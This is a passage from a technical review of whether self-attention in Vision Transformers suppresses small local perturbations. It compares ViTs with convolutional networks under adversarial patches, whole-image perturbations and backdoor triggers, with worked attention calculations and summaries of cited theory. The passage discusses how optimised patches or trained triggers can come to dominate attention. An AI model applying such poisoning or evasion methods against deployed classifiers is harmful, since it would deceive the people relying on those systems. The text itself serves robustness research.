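# Does global self-attention suppress local perturbations? Transformers, convolutional networks, and robustness to adversarial and backdoor attacks

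## The claim and what is needed to test it

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Most modern classifiers follow one of two designs. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small learned filters at every position, so each layer combines only nearby values. A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into square patches and processes them with self-attention, which lets every patch draw on every other patch in a single step. Attackers can fool both designs by altering the picture after training (an adversarial attack) or by tampering with the training data so that a pattern of their choice later produces a wrong label (a backdoor attack). Researchers have compared the two designs under both kinds of attack since ViTs appeared in 2020, and a recurring idea in their papers is that a small pattern has less effect on a ViT because self-attention weighs it against the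 rest of the picture.

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a recent version of the claim in *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending in model updates while keeping their data to themselves. They write that "global weighting schemes may suppress local structured perturbations to some extent", which would make it hard for certain backdoor or adversarial patterns to persist. This is a hedged remark about earlier work on Transformers, made before they present any experiments of their own.

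Wang and colleagues refer to "studies" but cite only one paper, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, Koohpayegani and colleagues, 2024), which reports the opposite. Subramanya and colleagues planted backdoors in a range of CNNs and Transformers, and in their abstract they call ViT "the least robust architecture". The most robust was ResMLP, which has no attention. They also propose the opposite mechanism, suspecting that self-attention can let the few patches that carry the trigger dominate the prediction.

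The reference cited for this claim contains evidence against it, but the claim could still be true. Wang and colleagues also report experiments in which a ViT requires more poisoned data than a CNN with skip connections, and those results have to be addressed separately.

The idea is older than either paper. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described it as a common belief in *Patch-Fool*, in order to challenge it. They wrote that early robustness studies had found ViTs harder to attack than CNNs, and had conjectured that this was because ViTs capture global interactions while CNNs rely on local features. They named *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) as a main source. But Shao and colleagues tested perturbations that cover the whole image, and they argue mainly from frequency, saying that ViTs learn fewer features made of fine, rapid variation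 between neighbouring pixels and so respond less to perturbations of that kind. The meaning of "local" seems to have shifted from fine-grained to confined to a small area. Evidence that ViTs resist a fine texture covering the whole image is only weak evidence that they resist a coarse white square in one corner.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies backdoors in semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of a scene), gives a more specific version of the claim. It suggests that global token interactions "can weaken the signal of small, localized triggers" because the trigger may not dominate attention consistently across scenes. It adds that the Transformers it discusses are still clearly susceptible.

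### How a CNN processes an image

The input is a colour picture, usually 224 by 224 pixels in this literature. The first layer of a CNN slides a set of small filters across it. Each filter is a grid of learned weights, often 3 by 3 for each colour channel. At each position, the layer multiplies the pixels under the filter by those weights and adds up the products. The next layer does the same to the output of the first. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, a unit (one number in the output grid) depends on a window 3 pixels wide. The window is 5 pixels wide after two layers and 7 after three.

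Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, analysed this window, which they call the receptive field. Extra layers widen it linearly. Subsampling, where a layer keeps only every second position, widens it by multiplication, and practical networks use both. The pixels inside the window do not count equally, though. A central pixel can reach the unit along many paths through the layers, and a pixel at the edge along very few, so influence falls off roughly as a Gaussian bell curve. For $n$ layers of uniform filters of width $k$, without subsampling, the standard deviation of that curve is

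$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With 24 layers of 3 by 3 filters, this gives 4 pixels, although the full window is 49 pixels wide. Most of the influence on the unit comes from within about 8 pixels of the window's centre.

In the early layers of a CNN, most units receive no input from a small pattern in one corner of the image. The few that do have little else in their window, so the pattern can drive them strongly. The CNN combines information from the whole image only later, as receptive fields grow and the network pools its final grid into one vector, and the pattern then has to compete with the rest of the image.

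### How a Vision Transformer processes an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ViT. The model cuts the 224 by 224 pixel picture into 196 patches, 14 across and 14 down, each 16 by 16 pixels. Each patch holds 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned linear map turns these into a vector, the patch's token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. A class token, which belongs to no patch, brings the number of tokens entering the first layer to 197. The model predicts the label from the class token's final state.

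Self-attention then lets the tokens exchange information. The operation comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed it for translating text. From each token the layer computes three vectors through learned linear maps: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$, and turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. These shares are the attention weights:

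$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large for training. The exponential divided by its denominator is the softmax function. The output $o_i$ is the sum of all the value vectors $v_j$, each multiplied by its share. Vaswani and colleagues write this for all tokens at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned maps.

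The argument for suppression starts from this formula. If all weights were equal, one altered patch would supply 1/197 of each sum, about half a percent. Vaswani and colleagues noted that averaging over positions reduces a model's "effective resolution", and they introduced multiple heads partly to counteract this.

The same formula also gives a reason to doubt the claim, because the attention weights depend on the tokens. Altering a patch changes its value vector, which is what the other tokens receive from it. It also changes the patch's key, and therefore its share in every other token's sum, so that share need not stay near 1/197.

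Skip connections and local attention heads both make a ViT less like one big average. Skip connections add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps its own content and receives the mixture on top. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found these connections even more influential in ViTs than in ResNets, the standard family of CNNs with skip connections. They also found that ViT tokens still correspond to their own place in the image at the last layer. These findings are hard to square with the account in Wang and colleagues, who credit skip connections with helping patterns survive in ResNets, because if they are right, ViTs have the same help. Raghu and colleagues also found that the lowest ViT layers contain both heads that gather from nearby patches and heads that gather from distant ones, at least after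 training on a very large dataset. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, did not learn to gather from nearby patches in their early layers. How global a ViT is therefore depends partly on its training.

The phrase "global weighting" also covers two separate properties: every patch can reach every other patch in one layer, and the weights depend on the input. ResMLP has only the first, because it combines all patches with weights that it learns in training and then keeps fixed for every picture. This report calls that fixed-weight mixing. A CNN has neither property, since its filters are local and fixed. Swin, a Transformer that computes attention inside small windows, has input-dependent weights but a mostly local reach. If global reach is what weakens a local pattern, ResMLP and ViT should both resist such patterns better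 than CNNs. A large gap between ResMLP and ViT would point to the input-dependent weights instead.

### The attacks, with an example of each

A whole-image perturbation changes every pixel by a tiny amount. Shao and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the attacker looks for the image $x'$ with the highest classifier loss among all images that differ from the original $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$ at any pixel.

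$$\max_{x'} \mathcal{L}(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change too small to notice. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces this example.

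Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes can fool a network. Suppose a linear unit multiplies $n$ inputs by weights of average magnitude $m$ and adds the results. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its own weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$. Random noise of the same size per pixel has an expected effect of zero because its contributions tend to cancel, and for weights of similar size it typically changes the sum by only about $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}$. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 inputs, so the optimised change affects this unit nearly 390 times as strongly as typical random noise under the same limit, and a model that tolerates the noise may have no defence against the optimised change.

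An adversarial patch confines the attack to one small region, where the pixels can take any value. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed one as a sticker. Their classifier correctly recognised a banana on a table, but classified the scene as a toaster when the sticker was placed next to the banana. The classifier was a CNN, so a small pattern can determine the output despite the rest of the scene in a network without attention. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which worked far less well than the optimised patch. Brown and colleagues optimised their sticker to work on any scene, at any position. Other attacks optimise a new patch for each picture, which is much easier for the attacker and allows smaller patches.

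In a backdoor attack the model itself is the thing the attacker alters. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a traffic-sign classifier that handled ordinary signs well but took a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed-limit sign. The note is the trigger. They contrasted this with adversarial examples, which they likened to bugs in an honest model. In the notation of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, the attacker wants a classifier $f$ with

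$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(B(x)) = c(y)$$

where $B$ adds the trigger to a picture and $c$ gives the label the attacker wants. To get it, the attacker replaces a share of the training pairs $(x, y)$ with pairs $(B(x), c(y))$. That share is the poisoning rate.

Triggers can take forms other than notes or squares. Nguyen and Tran's trigger is a slight, smooth warp of the entire picture, which adds no content and which people rarely notice. A blended trigger is a faint image laid over the original, usually covering the whole picture. Usage varies, however. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) still takes patch, blended and warping triggers as its three test cases, but its "blended" trigger is the corner patch made translucent. In hidden-trigger attacks, which Subramanya and colleagues used among others, the poisoned pictures carry correct labels and do not show the trigger, which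 first appears in the model's input after deployment.

### Four meanings of "suppress"

Papers that speak of suppression measure different things, and a ViT could pass on one measure and fail on another.

The most literal sense is that the pattern changes the network's internal representation less. Wang and colleagues define a score for this. For layer $l$ with output $f^{(l)}$, picture $x$ and pattern $\delta$, they take

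$$R_l(\delta) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f^{(l)}(x+\delta)}{\partial \delta}\right\rVert_2$$

and add these responses over all layers with weights $\alpha_l$. A low total, on their reading, means that the network filters the pattern out. The derivative has a drawback for this purpose: it measures how strongly the layer would respond to a further small change, and not how far the pattern has already moved the layer's output. Comparing $f^{(l)}(x+\delta)$ directly with $f^{(l)}(x)$, relative to the size of the latter, would be closer to the claim. The weights are a problem too. Wang and colleagues give more weight to deeper layers and to layers with residual (that is, skip) or dense connections, so some of any gap between architectures comes from that choice.

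A second sense is that the pattern changes the prediction less often. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, measure this with the fooling rate, which is the share of pictures originally classified correctly by both models that each model gets wrong after the perturbation. Other papers report robust accuracy, the share of perturbed pictures that a model still gets right. Neither measure follows from the size of the internal change, because a large shift doesn't change the label if the final layer ignores its direction, and a small shift does if it crosses a decision boundary.

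With backdoors, "suppress" can mean that the pattern is harder for the model to learn as a trigger. *Poisoning the Pixels* uses the word in this sense. We measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, at a given poisoning rate. This sense concerns training, and a pattern that does nothing to a clean model, such as a yellow note on a stop sign, may still be very easy to learn as a trigger. We also cannot tell from a high ASR what the model learned. Nguyen and Tran found that networks trained in the standard way on their warped pictures learned pixel-level artefacts of the warping instead of the warp itself.

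The claim may instead be that the attacker needs more poisoned data to reach the same ASR, which is how Wang and colleagues report their ViT result. Both this claim and the one about learnability can be tested by plotting ASR against poisoning rate. Learnability is compared through the models' ASR at a fixed poisoning rate, and the amount of poison needed through the rate at which each model reaches a fixed ASR. Two models that both end near the top of the plot can need quite different amounts of poison and still be almost equally vulnerable at high poisoning rates. A model that needs more poison therefore gives the defender a real advantage, but a much weaker one than a model that does not learn the trigger.

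### Which patterns, and which models

A comparison also has to specify the pattern, mainly where it lies and how its pixels were chosen. How the pixels were chosen determines whether the pattern is adapted to the model or the model to the pattern.

| Pattern | Where it lies | Its pixels | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption of a patch (noise, blur) | One region | Random, or from a fixed recipe | Nothing |
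| Adversarial patch | One region | Optimised against a trained model | The pattern |
| Whole-image perturbation | Every pixel | Optimised against a trained model | The pattern |
| Patch trigger | One region | Fixed before training | The model |
| Blended or warping trigger | Usually the whole image | Fixed before training | The model |

The dilution argument seems most plausible in the top row, where neither the pattern nor the network has been optimised to give the altered patch a large share of the attention weights. With an adversarial patch, the attacker can search for pixels whose keys receive a large share. In a backdoor attack the pixels are fixed, but training can adjust the query and key maps until the trigger receives that share. Some attackers do both. Subramanya and colleagues mention an earlier attack on ViTs whose trigger was optimised to draw as much attention as possible.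 So even a solid finding that ViTs ignore corrupted patches does not carry over to the other rows without a separate test.

For a ViT, the pattern's position on the patch grid also matters. A 16 by 16 pattern that coincides with one grid cell changes every pixel in a single token. Shifted by half a cell both horizontally and vertically, it changes a quarter of the pixels in each of four tokens. The 30 by 30 trigger in the hidden-trigger experiments of Subramanya and colleagues touches between four and nine cells, depending on its position. A CNN has no such grid of input patches, so an attack with aligned patches, like the one Gu, Tresp and Qin use, matches the ViT's input units but not the CNN's. Fu and colleagues point to two more variables within a patch, how many pixels change and by how much, and they think these largely determine which architecture is more robust.

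Fu and colleagues suspected that ViTs had looked robust partly because researchers tested them with attacks built for CNNs. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the model's architecture and defence, guards against that mistake. Without one, a low fooling rate may only show that the attack was poorly suited to the model.

Gu, Tresp and Qin point out that popular ResNets and ViTs also differ in their training setup, including pretraining data, augmentation (the random cropping, recolouring and mixing of training pictures), input size and normalisation, any of which can affect robustness. They therefore matched the training by giving a ResNet exactly the same settings as a DeiT (a ViT trained on ImageNet alone) of similar size. Shao and colleagues instead tested public models that their designers had tuned separately, arguing that any single recipe could favour one architecture. That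 concern is reasonable, and theirs is the right comparison for someone deciding which existing model to download, but it cannot show that self-attention causes a difference because too much else differs between the models. Matched training is a better test of what global weighting does, and an experiment that replaces the attention layers with fixed-weight mixing and leaves the rest of the network unchanged would be better still.

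## Theory: how much one altered patch can change the output

### One attention layer

Suppose an attacker alters patch $k$ and leaves every other patch alone. In a layer with fixed-weight mixing, the weights don't depend on the picture, so the output at token $i$ moves by

$$\Delta o_i = a_{ik}\,(v_k' - v_k)$$

where the prime marks a quantity after the alteration. With 196 equal weights, that is 1/196 of the change in the patch's value vector. This is the whole of the dilution argument, and for such a layer it is correct.

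Self-attention needs one more step. Take any token $i$ other than the altered one. In the first layer its query is unchanged, and so are the keys of all the other unaltered tokens, so the only score that moves is its score with patch $k$. The weight on that patch goes from $a_{ik}$ to $a_{ik}'$. The weights must still add up to one, so all the others shrink or grow by a common factor. Let $m_i$ be the average of the other tokens' value vectors, weighted by their shares relative to each other. This average stays the same. The output was $a_{ik}v_k + (1-a_{ik})m_i$ before the alteration, and subtracting it from the new output gives

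$$\Delta o_i = a_{ik}\,(v_k' - v_k) + (a_{ik}' - a_{ik})\,(v_k' - m_i)$$

The first term is the same as the fixed-weight result. The second comes from the shift in weights. If the altered patch gains weight, the output moves away from the average of the other patches' values and towards the altered patch's value. Fixed-weight mixing, as in ResMLP, has no second term. The altered token's query also changes, so all of its weights can change at once.

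How large the second term gets depends on $a_{ik}'$. Leave out the class token, and suppose that the 195 unaltered patches have equal scores while the altered patch scores $s$ above them. Its weight is then

$$a = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 195}$$

| Score lead $s$ | Weight of one altered patch | Joint weight of nine altered patches | Gain in the single patch's weight per unit of $s$ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
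| −3 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.5% | 4.6% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9% | 49% | 8.5 |
| 5.27 | 50% | 90% | 25 |
| 8 | 94% | 99% | 5.8 |

So under the same formula, an altered patch can be diluted or can dominate, depending on its score. The 30 by 30 trigger of Subramanya and colleagues can touch at most nine patches, which together reach half the attention weight when their scores exceed the others by only about 3.

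Using more patches would not help much. The lead an altered patch needs to receive half the attention weight is the natural logarithm of the number of unaltered patches, so cutting the image into 784 patches of 8 by 8 pixels raises it only from 5.27 to 6.66. This gain disappears if the attacker's square stays the same size in pixels. A 16 by 16 square then covers four of the 784 patches, which leaves 195 unaltered patches for each altered one, as before.

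A lead of 5 or 8 is realistic if the patch's key aligns closely with the query, but unlikely if the two are unrelated. The score is their dot product divided by $\sqrt{d}$, and $d = 64$ is a common size for one attention head. Suppose the entries of queries and keys are typically about 1 in size, so that each vector has length 8. Two unrelated vectors then have a dot product of around ±8 and a score of around ±1, which gives the patch between 0.2% and 1.4% of the weight. A key that points exactly along the query has a dot product of 64 and a score of 8. If the other patches score zero, it gets 94% of the weight (about 90% if their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1). Goodfellow and colleagues described the same gap between aligned perturbations and random noise.

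That calculation shows what the formula allows, but the queries and keys in a trained network can be longer or shorter than it assumes. An attacker also can't set the key directly, and can only change pixels, which affect the key through the layers in between.

The last column of the table helps interpret the response score of Wang and colleagues (2026), which is built on a derivative. The derivative of the weight with respect to $s$ is $a(1-a)$, which is small both when attention ignores the patch and when the patch holds nearly all the weight. A low score could therefore come from a suppressed pattern or from one that already dominates attention.

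Attention does limit the damage an altered patch can do, because each head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors and so always lies within their convex hull. At worst, the patch can replace a head's output with its own value vector.

### Convolutional networks average too

A standard ResNet turns a 224 by 224 image into a final 7 by 7 grid and averages the 49 feature vectors before it predicts a label. Each position has a fixed weight of about 2%, roughly four times that of one patch under equal attention. This averaging also dilutes a local change, but a small pattern usually reaches several of the 49 positions because their receptive fields overlap.

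One position can also dominate the pooled feature in a CNN, through the size of its features instead of its weight. If it responds $r$ times as strongly as each of the 48 others, it supplies $r/(r+48)$ of the sum, so $r$ corresponds to $e^s$ in attention. To supply half of the sum, a pattern needs a response 48 times the usual one in a CNN, or a score lead of 5.27 in an attention head. Which is easier to reach depends on the trained weights, so we can't rank the two architectures from the formulas alone.

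Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, treat attention as a trainable form of spatial smoothing, related to the simple 2 by 2 blur that improves the accuracy and robustness of CNNs. When they removed the class token from a ViT and classified from a plain average over the tokens, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, rose by 2.7 percentage points. Restricting attention to a window of 5 by 5 positions also gave a lower test error than global attention on the same data. They conclude that attention helps mainly because its weights depend on the input, and less because of its long reach. Their evidence concerns accuracy and optimisation, so it does not refute a claim about attacks, but it fits poorly with an account that credits all of attention's benefits to global reach.

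### One symbol in a long input

The closest result to a proof of suppression comes from work on formal languages. In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that replacing one symbol in an input of length $n$ changes the final activation of a softmax Transformer with one or more layers by at most order $1/n$. Hahn contrasts this with recurrent networks, which read the input one symbol at a time and in which a single symbol can change the final state however long the input is.

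The catch is in the constants, which depend on the weight matrices. If all scores lie between $-C$ and $C$, the largest possible attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{2C}}{e^{2C}+n-1} \le \frac{e^{2C}}{n}$$

For $C = 4$ the right-hand side is $2981/n$. This limits the weight only when it is below one, which requires about 3,000 tokens. At 196 tokens the weight can still reach 94%. The theorem applies to a fixed network as its input grows, whereas a ViT is trained for a fixed number of patches.

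Hahn also gives a contrasting example, in which a Transformer with hard attention can recognise whether a string consists only of ones. Under hard attention, each head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position. A head attends to a zero if there is one, and the network then rejects the string. A single zero at any position therefore flips the output, much as a backdoor trigger has to.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, examined whether the $1/n$ result limits what a Transformer can decide. They built one by hand that accepts a string if its first symbol is a 1. Its output before the final step is

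$$\frac{e^c}{e^c+n-1}\left(\pm\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

with a plus sign for accepted strings. The fraction is the weight from the worked example, with $c$ in place of $s$. As the string gets longer the output shrinks towards zero, as Hahn proved it must, but its sign is always right, and the construction classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly. So a change in one symbol can have a very small effect on the activation and still decide the label.

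Layer normalisation, which ViTs also use, can then make the small effect large again. It shifts and rescales each token's vector to zero mean and unit variance, usually followed by a learned rescaling. Chiang and Cholak proved that with layer normalisation a Transformer can reach arbitrarily high confidence at any input length, provided that the small constant implementations add to the variance is set to zero. With the usual nonzero constant, confidence in their tests improved but still fell as strings grew. They also multiplied the attention scores by $\log n$, which replaces $e^c$ by $n^c$ and stops long inputs from diluting the chosen position. These constructions for strings show that dilution is not built into the architecture, but not that ordinary training finds such solutions for images.

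### Attention as a low-pass filter

Another argument for suppression is based on spatial frequencies. The tokens of a ViT form a 14 by 14 grid. Slow changes in value across the grid are low frequencies, and differences between neighbouring tokens are high frequencies. Averaging smooths out the differences between neighbours, so it acts as a low-pass filter.

Park and Kim measured this in a ViT on ImageNet. Nearly all attention layers reduced the high-frequency part of the token grid, but the early ones amplified it. The MLP layers (small networks that process each token separately) also amplified high frequencies, as did the convolutions in a ResNet. When Park and Kim added random noise limited to one frequency band, the ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and the ViT to low-frequency noise.

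A change in a single token contains all grid frequencies equally, so a low-pass filter weakens it. Full averaging leaves 1/196 of the change in every token, and the Euclidean length of the change over the whole grid falls to 1/14 of its original value. This supports the claim that global self-attention suppresses local perturbations when the disturbance is random or fixed and the weights are fixed.

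It supports less than it seems to, because the filter works between tokens. Fine detail inside a 16 by 16 patch ends up in the components of a single token, and attention does not smooth across those components. A faint texture that repeats every 8 pixels is high-frequency in the image, but it changes every patch embedding by the same amount, so it is constant on the token grid and averaging does not remove it. A square that covers many patches is also mostly low-frequency on the token grid.

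The bigger problem is that the altered patch can change the filter. If every token puts 94% of its attention weight on that patch, the outputs are nearly identical, so the result is very smooth but mostly a copy of the altered patch. The noise experiments could not show this because nobody had optimised the noise to attract attention.

### Loss of differences between tokens

Repeated averaging should make tokens more and more alike, and Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is Not All You Need*, proved that in networks made only of attention layers this happens extremely fast. They take the matrix of tokens $X$ and subtract the nearest matrix whose rows are all identical. What remains, $\mathrm{res}(X)$, measures how much the tokens differ. For $L$ layers with one head each,

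$$\lVert \mathrm{res}(X^L)\rVert \le \left(\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \lVert \mathrm{res}(X)\rVert^{3^L}$$

where $\beta$ is a limit on the size of the weight matrices. In effect each layer cubes the difference and multiplies it by $4\beta/\sqrt{d}$. If that factor is 0.5 and the tokens start with a difference of 1, the bound is 0.5 after one layer, 0.06 after two and 0.0001 after three. The cubing happens because similar tokens also produce similar attention weights, which mix them faster still.

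Starting from a difference of 2, however, the same bound gives 4 after one layer and 32 after two, so it guarantees nothing. An attacker who can make one token very different from the rest may be outside the range where the theorem applies. (In their experiments Dong and colleagues saw collapse well beyond the range that the theory covers, so this is a gap in the proof more than a known escape.)

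The assumption that there are no skip connections clearly fails in a real ViT. Skip connections create a path that bypasses every attention layer and preserves the differences between tokens in full. Dong and colleagues tested three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 128-token excerpts from Wikipedia biographies, and the tokens collapsed quickly only when the skip connections were removed. MLP layers can also slow the collapse, but Dong and colleagues warn that they must be more sensitive to their inputs to do so, which makes the model less robust to perturbations. Layer normalisation made no difference in their analysis.

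They also isolated paths of different lengths in small Transformers trained to memorise sequences, sort letters and find convex hulls. Paths through a single attention layer kept much of the accuracy, while long paths did little better than guessing. If ViTs work in a similar way, the content of an altered patch is averaged only once or twice along the paths that contribute most to accuracy.

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about skip connections than Dong and colleagues. It argues that multiple heads, MLPs and skip connections amplify low and high frequencies by the same factor, so they only slow the dilution of the high ones. The two results are compatible because Dong and colleagues measure the absolute difference between tokens, while the 2022 paper measures that difference relative to the part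 all tokens share. For example, in a toy network where each layer adds the average of all tokens to every token, the difference between two tokens stays the same, but the shared part doubles at every layer. After 12 layers, the difference is 4,096 times smaller relative to the shared part.

Whether trained ViTs behave like the toy network is an empirical matter, and Park and Kim's finding that MLP layers raise high frequencies suggests that they do so only in part. The bound in *Anti-Oversmoothing* also contains the factor

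$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}$$

The fraction under the root is $n$ times the attention weight of a token whose attention score exceeds every other token's by $2\alpha$. The factor is 1 when all tokens must have equal scores, and it rises to $\sqrt{n}$, or 14 for 196 patches, when one token can take all the weight. The guarantee of smoothing is therefore weakest when one token can dominate, which is the case that matters most for an attack.

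Losing the differences between tokens may not protect a classifier, for two more reasons. First, identical tokens can all be wrong if the vector they share comes mainly from the altered patch. Second, smoothing removes the difference between a small bird and the sky as readily as the difference between a trigger and its surroundings. A network that recognises small objects must therefore have some way to preserve local evidence, and an attacker can try to use it.

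Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Relevant and Irrelevant*, provide evidence that attention has no fixed tendency to suppress or preserve perturbations. They trained six-layer networks, with and without attention, to fill in masked symbols in artificial sequences of 64 symbols, and measured how quickly perturbations decayed through the layers. On sequences with only very short-range correlations, the Transformer damped every kind of perturbation faster than the network without attention. On sequences with longer-range correlations, it selectively preserved the slowly decaying patterns. They conclude that the effect depends on the structure of the data and not on the architecture. The networks were small, with one head per layer and no position information, and the perturbations were not optimised. Images have long-range structure, so the selective case may be more relevant to them, but this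 is a guess.

*A Functorial Formulation of Neighborhood Aggregating Deep Learning* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also gives a more abstract argument in favour of Transformers. It traces several weaknesses of CNNs, including adversarial ones, to the way these networks assemble a global answer from local neighbourhoods, and names attention among the methods that get around this. Park, Choi and colleagues call the argument a theoretical heuristic. It doesn't estimate how far an altered patch moves the output of either architecture, so it can't settle this question.

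### No global limit on sensitivity

The opposing theory starts from worst cases. A function $f$ is Lipschitz if there is a constant $K$ such that

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x')\rVert \le K\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant $K$, a change in its input never produces a change in its output more than $K$ times as large. A CNN built from convolutions and simple nonlinearities always has such a constant, which is at most the product of its layers' largest stretching factors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard self-attention has no such constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

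A case with one-dimensional tokens shows why. Suppose one token has the value 0 and 196 others are split equally between 10 and −10. The score of two tokens is their product, and the value vectors are the tokens themselves. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it averages them all equally and its output is 0. If it moves to 0.1, its scores with the others become 1 and −1, the weights shift towards the positive tokens, and its output rises to about 7.6. With fixed equal weights, the output would have risen by 0.0005. Kim and colleagues showed that the rate of change at 0 grows with the variance of the other tokens, and since the variance can be arbitrarily large, so can the rate.

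The jump occurs in the altered token's own output. It affects other tokens only in the next layer, according to their attention weights on that token.

This theorem does not show that ViTs are more fragile than CNNs. Its main assumption, unbounded inputs, fails in practice because pixel values have a fixed range and layer normalisation limits the size of the tokens that enter each attention layer. Kim and colleagues note that bounded inputs restore a finite Lipschitz constant, which depends on the range. A finite constant can also be too large to be useful. If each of 50 convolutional layers can stretch its input by a factor of 1.5, multiplying these factors gives a bound of more than 600 million. Computing the exact constant for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

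The theorem does show that the attention formula alone cannot guarantee suppression. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) collects later bounds that hold for inputs within a limited region, and these grow with the number of tokens and the size of the inputs. Hahn's bound shrinks with the number of tokens because it covers a change to one symbol as the input grows around it, whereas a Lipschitz bound has to cover the worst possible input and a change to any or all of the tokens. Kim and colleagues also designed a version of attention that does have a Lipschitz constant, using distances instead of dot products. Its bound still grows with the number of tokens $N$, in proportion to $\log N$ or $\sqrt{N}\log N$ depending on how the change is measured.

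### When training teaches attention to select a trigger

None of these results covers backdoors, where the pattern stays fixed and the weights adapt to it. Wang and Arora (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, analysed this case for a very simple Transformer with a single attention head and two classes. The input has $T$ tokens. A few relevant tokens carry a signal $\mu_y$ for the correct class $y$ plus noise, and the rest are pure noise. The network attends from an extra learned token $p$ and predicts the sign of

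$$f(X) = \nu^\top X^\top\, \mathrm{softmax}(XWp)$$

where $W$ combines the query and key maps and $\nu$ is the prediction head. To poison an example, the attacker replaces some of the noise tokens with a trigger vector and flips the label, and leaves the relevant tokens as they were. The trigger is $\alpha$ times as long as the genuine signal, and $\beta$ is the poisoning rate.

The theorem holds when the trigger strength $\alpha$ is large enough and the poisoning rate $\beta$ is small enough. A lower poisoning rate requires a stronger trigger, and a stronger trigger lowers the maximum poisoning rate allowed. For example, when the trigger and the signal occupy similar numbers of tokens, the theorem holds if $\alpha$ grows in proportion to $T$ and $\beta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T^2$. Under these conditions, after enough training, the network fits all training examples, including the poisoned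 ones. With high probability, it classifies clean test inputs correctly and misclassifies triggered ones, even though the genuine signal is still present.

Wang and Arora ran three simulations with one relevant token and one trigger token:

| Trigger strength $\alpha$ | Poisoning rate $\beta$ | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
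| 4 | 40% | 69.1% | 0% |

In the second run, the trigger was as long as the genuine signal but had no effect on test inputs. It was suppressed in the sense that the model did not learn a usable trigger. Making the trigger four times as long completely reversed this result. In the third run, the backdoor worked, but the model lost so much clean accuracy that its owner would probably notice. Wang and Arora's condition, "sufficiently strong but not overly dominant", therefore has a lower limit, below which the trigger does not work, and an upper limit, above which the model no longer looks normal.

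The theorem shows that the attack succeeds under certain conditions, including a trigger strength that grows with $T$, but it does not prove that weaker triggers fail. This suggests that longer inputs dilute the trigger, but does not establish it. Several of the theorem's assumptions are also far from a real ViT, which has many layers and heads, skip connections and MLPs. Layer normalisation removes most differences in the length of token vectors before attention, so an attacker could not just make a trigger token $T$ times longer. The network would have to learn queries that match the trigger's direction, and it has many layers in which to do so. The analysis shows that attention can learn to select a trigger, but not whether it does so more easily than other architectures, because it includes neither a CNN nor fixed-weight mixing.

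### Adversarial training

Training can also push attention the other way. In adversarial training, the model learns from examples that an attack has perturbed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of this method for simplified ViTs, in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*. In their data, one patch carries the class signal $\mu$ and the others are noise. The attacker may move every patch by up to a distance $\tau$. The model is one softmax attention layer, followed by an average over its outputs and a fixed linear output layer.

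They find three regimes, which depend on how $\tau$ compares with the strength of the signal.

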